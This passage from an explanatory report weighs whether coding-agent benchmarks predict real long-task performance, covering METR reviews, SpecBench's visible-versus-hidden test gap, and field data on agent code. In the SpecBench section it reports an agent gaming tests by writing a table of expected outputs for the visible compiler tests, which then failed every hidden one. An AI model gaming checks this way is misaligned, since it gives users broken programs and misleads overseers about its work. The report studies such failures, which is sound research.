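Several features of the study may make the agents look worse than they would in practice. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, which would have raised the standard for comparison. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents. However, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

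OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that benchmark tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review 31 AI changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution on only one task. In this sample, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

The study doesn't show whether maintainers would reject the same tasks on every run. An agent that always passed the tests would have a pass^5 of 100% under the tests. If maintainers accepted half of its changes, its pass^5 under review could be as high as agent A's 50% or as low as agent B's 3.1%.

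### Features that work separately but fail together

The gap between passing tests and building a working program can grow with the program's size. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The agent receives the full specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

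One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, then group and filter the result. One agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join.

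Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size predicted the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit.

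Part of the increase may come from the larger programs having fewer visible tests for their size. Programs in the smallest group averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while those in the largest averaged 45,600 lines and 54. That is about ten visible tests per thousand lines for the small programs and about one for the large ones. Real projects may have the same shortage of tests, but these results can't show that agents become less careful as their work gets longer.

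A large gap also doesn't always mean that an agent gamed the tests. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do much of the work once they had feedback. The gap grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. In those cases, the agents may have been unable to make the features work together.

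Deliberate exploits were rare, but one shows how retrying with a weak checker can make the result worse. In a search where the agent had to build a C compiler, one attempt produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt instead produced a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score, so the extra attempts left the user with a program that did not work.

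### What survives in real projects

Field records show how agents perform when their work has to satisfy users rather than pass a benchmark. By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from 707 public projects. Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% were kept in commits, the saved versions of a project.

The figure was 44.3% in the first release of the data, from April, which had about 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. Better agents may explain some of the increase, but the mix of agents and projects also changed. For example, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

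Discarded code isn't always a failure. An agent may write a short script to reproduce a bug, and the developer can delete it once the bug is fixed. An agent may also replace its own first draft, or a developer may rewrite the agent's idea in another file. The last case seems uncommon, since 92 of 100 manually checked deletions had no recognisable counterpart in the committed code. The check doesn't show whether the deleted code was wrong or had served its purpose.

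Surviving code is also not always a success. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the developer and agent shared the writing. The agent's code may have been better in those sessions, or developers may have reviewed it less carefully. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per thousand lines in the mostly agent-written commits and 0.15 in the shared ones.

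The records also leave out sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6. The developers in the sample chose to publish their sessions, which may not represent work inside companies.

Developers rarely left these agents alone for long. In the Claude Code sessions, the median stretch of work between user messages lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of the turns. A project can therefore last for weeks in short stretches of agent work, with a person catching mistakes between them. Short benchmarks may be a better guide to this kind of use than to an unattended run of several hours.

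*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, but 5,785 of those sessions come from SWE-chat, so the two collections aren't fully independent. Ordinary sessions don't restart the same job from the same files, so neither collection can be used to calculate pass^k. Both collections cover only coding, so they provide little evidence about web agents that book or buy things.

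### Work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's longer tasks. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents were taking on increasingly complex work and succeeding more often. OpenAI considers them capable of well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen reports that in November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Both statements can be true if staff also assign many shorter tasks that are less clearly defined.

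*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this kind of internal data with time horizons based on benchmarks. In Naam's figures for matching models, the benchmark-based 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 41 times as long as Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work.

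The internal results are a serious warning, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a broader index of AI capability, not from direct measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because the request was unclear or a file was missing. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even an otherwise perfect agent would never exceed 80% success, so its 80% horizon would be a poor measure of how long a task it could handle. The 46% success rate at two to four hours suggests that the gap would be quite different at a 50% threshold.

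### Lower scores, new rankings and less consistency

The failure of short benchmarks to predict long use can mean three different things: agents score lower on long tasks, their ranking changes, or their repeated runs agree less. Any one of these can happen without the others. Suppose agent C passes 90% of short tasks and agent D passes 80%, and each passes the same tasks every time. Their results on long tasks could differ in these ways:

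| Agent C, long tasks | Agent D, long tasks | Which tasks fail | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | The same ones in every run | Scores fall |
| 80% | 90% | The same ones in every run | The ranking reverses |
| 90% | 80% | Any task, at random in each run | Consistency falls |

In the last row, two runs of the same long task would end differently 18% of the time for agent C and 32% for agent D, compared with 0% for both on short tasks.

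There is strong evidence that agents succeed less often on longer or harder tasks. It comes from METR's horizons, the live-website tasks in Odysseys and the study by Khanal and colleagues. These results don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, but the lower success rates are still useful for estimating how often an agent will finish similar work.

The evidence on rankings is mixed. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on very long ones, but its lead on the short tasks was narrow. Agents that score about the same under one checker can also differ under another. In METR's review, GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality. In SpecBench, models scored about the same on the visible tests, but those with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, tended to do better on the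 hidden tests. A short benchmark can therefore predict how models rank on large programs even when the short, visible tests of those programs do not.

Evidence that consistency falls as tasks get longer is the weakest of the three, because few studies run the same agent repeatedly at several task lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 had unreliable results on 10 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. That alone doesn't show that length caused the inconsistency, because the agent could be just as inconsistent on short tasks that were equally hard for it.
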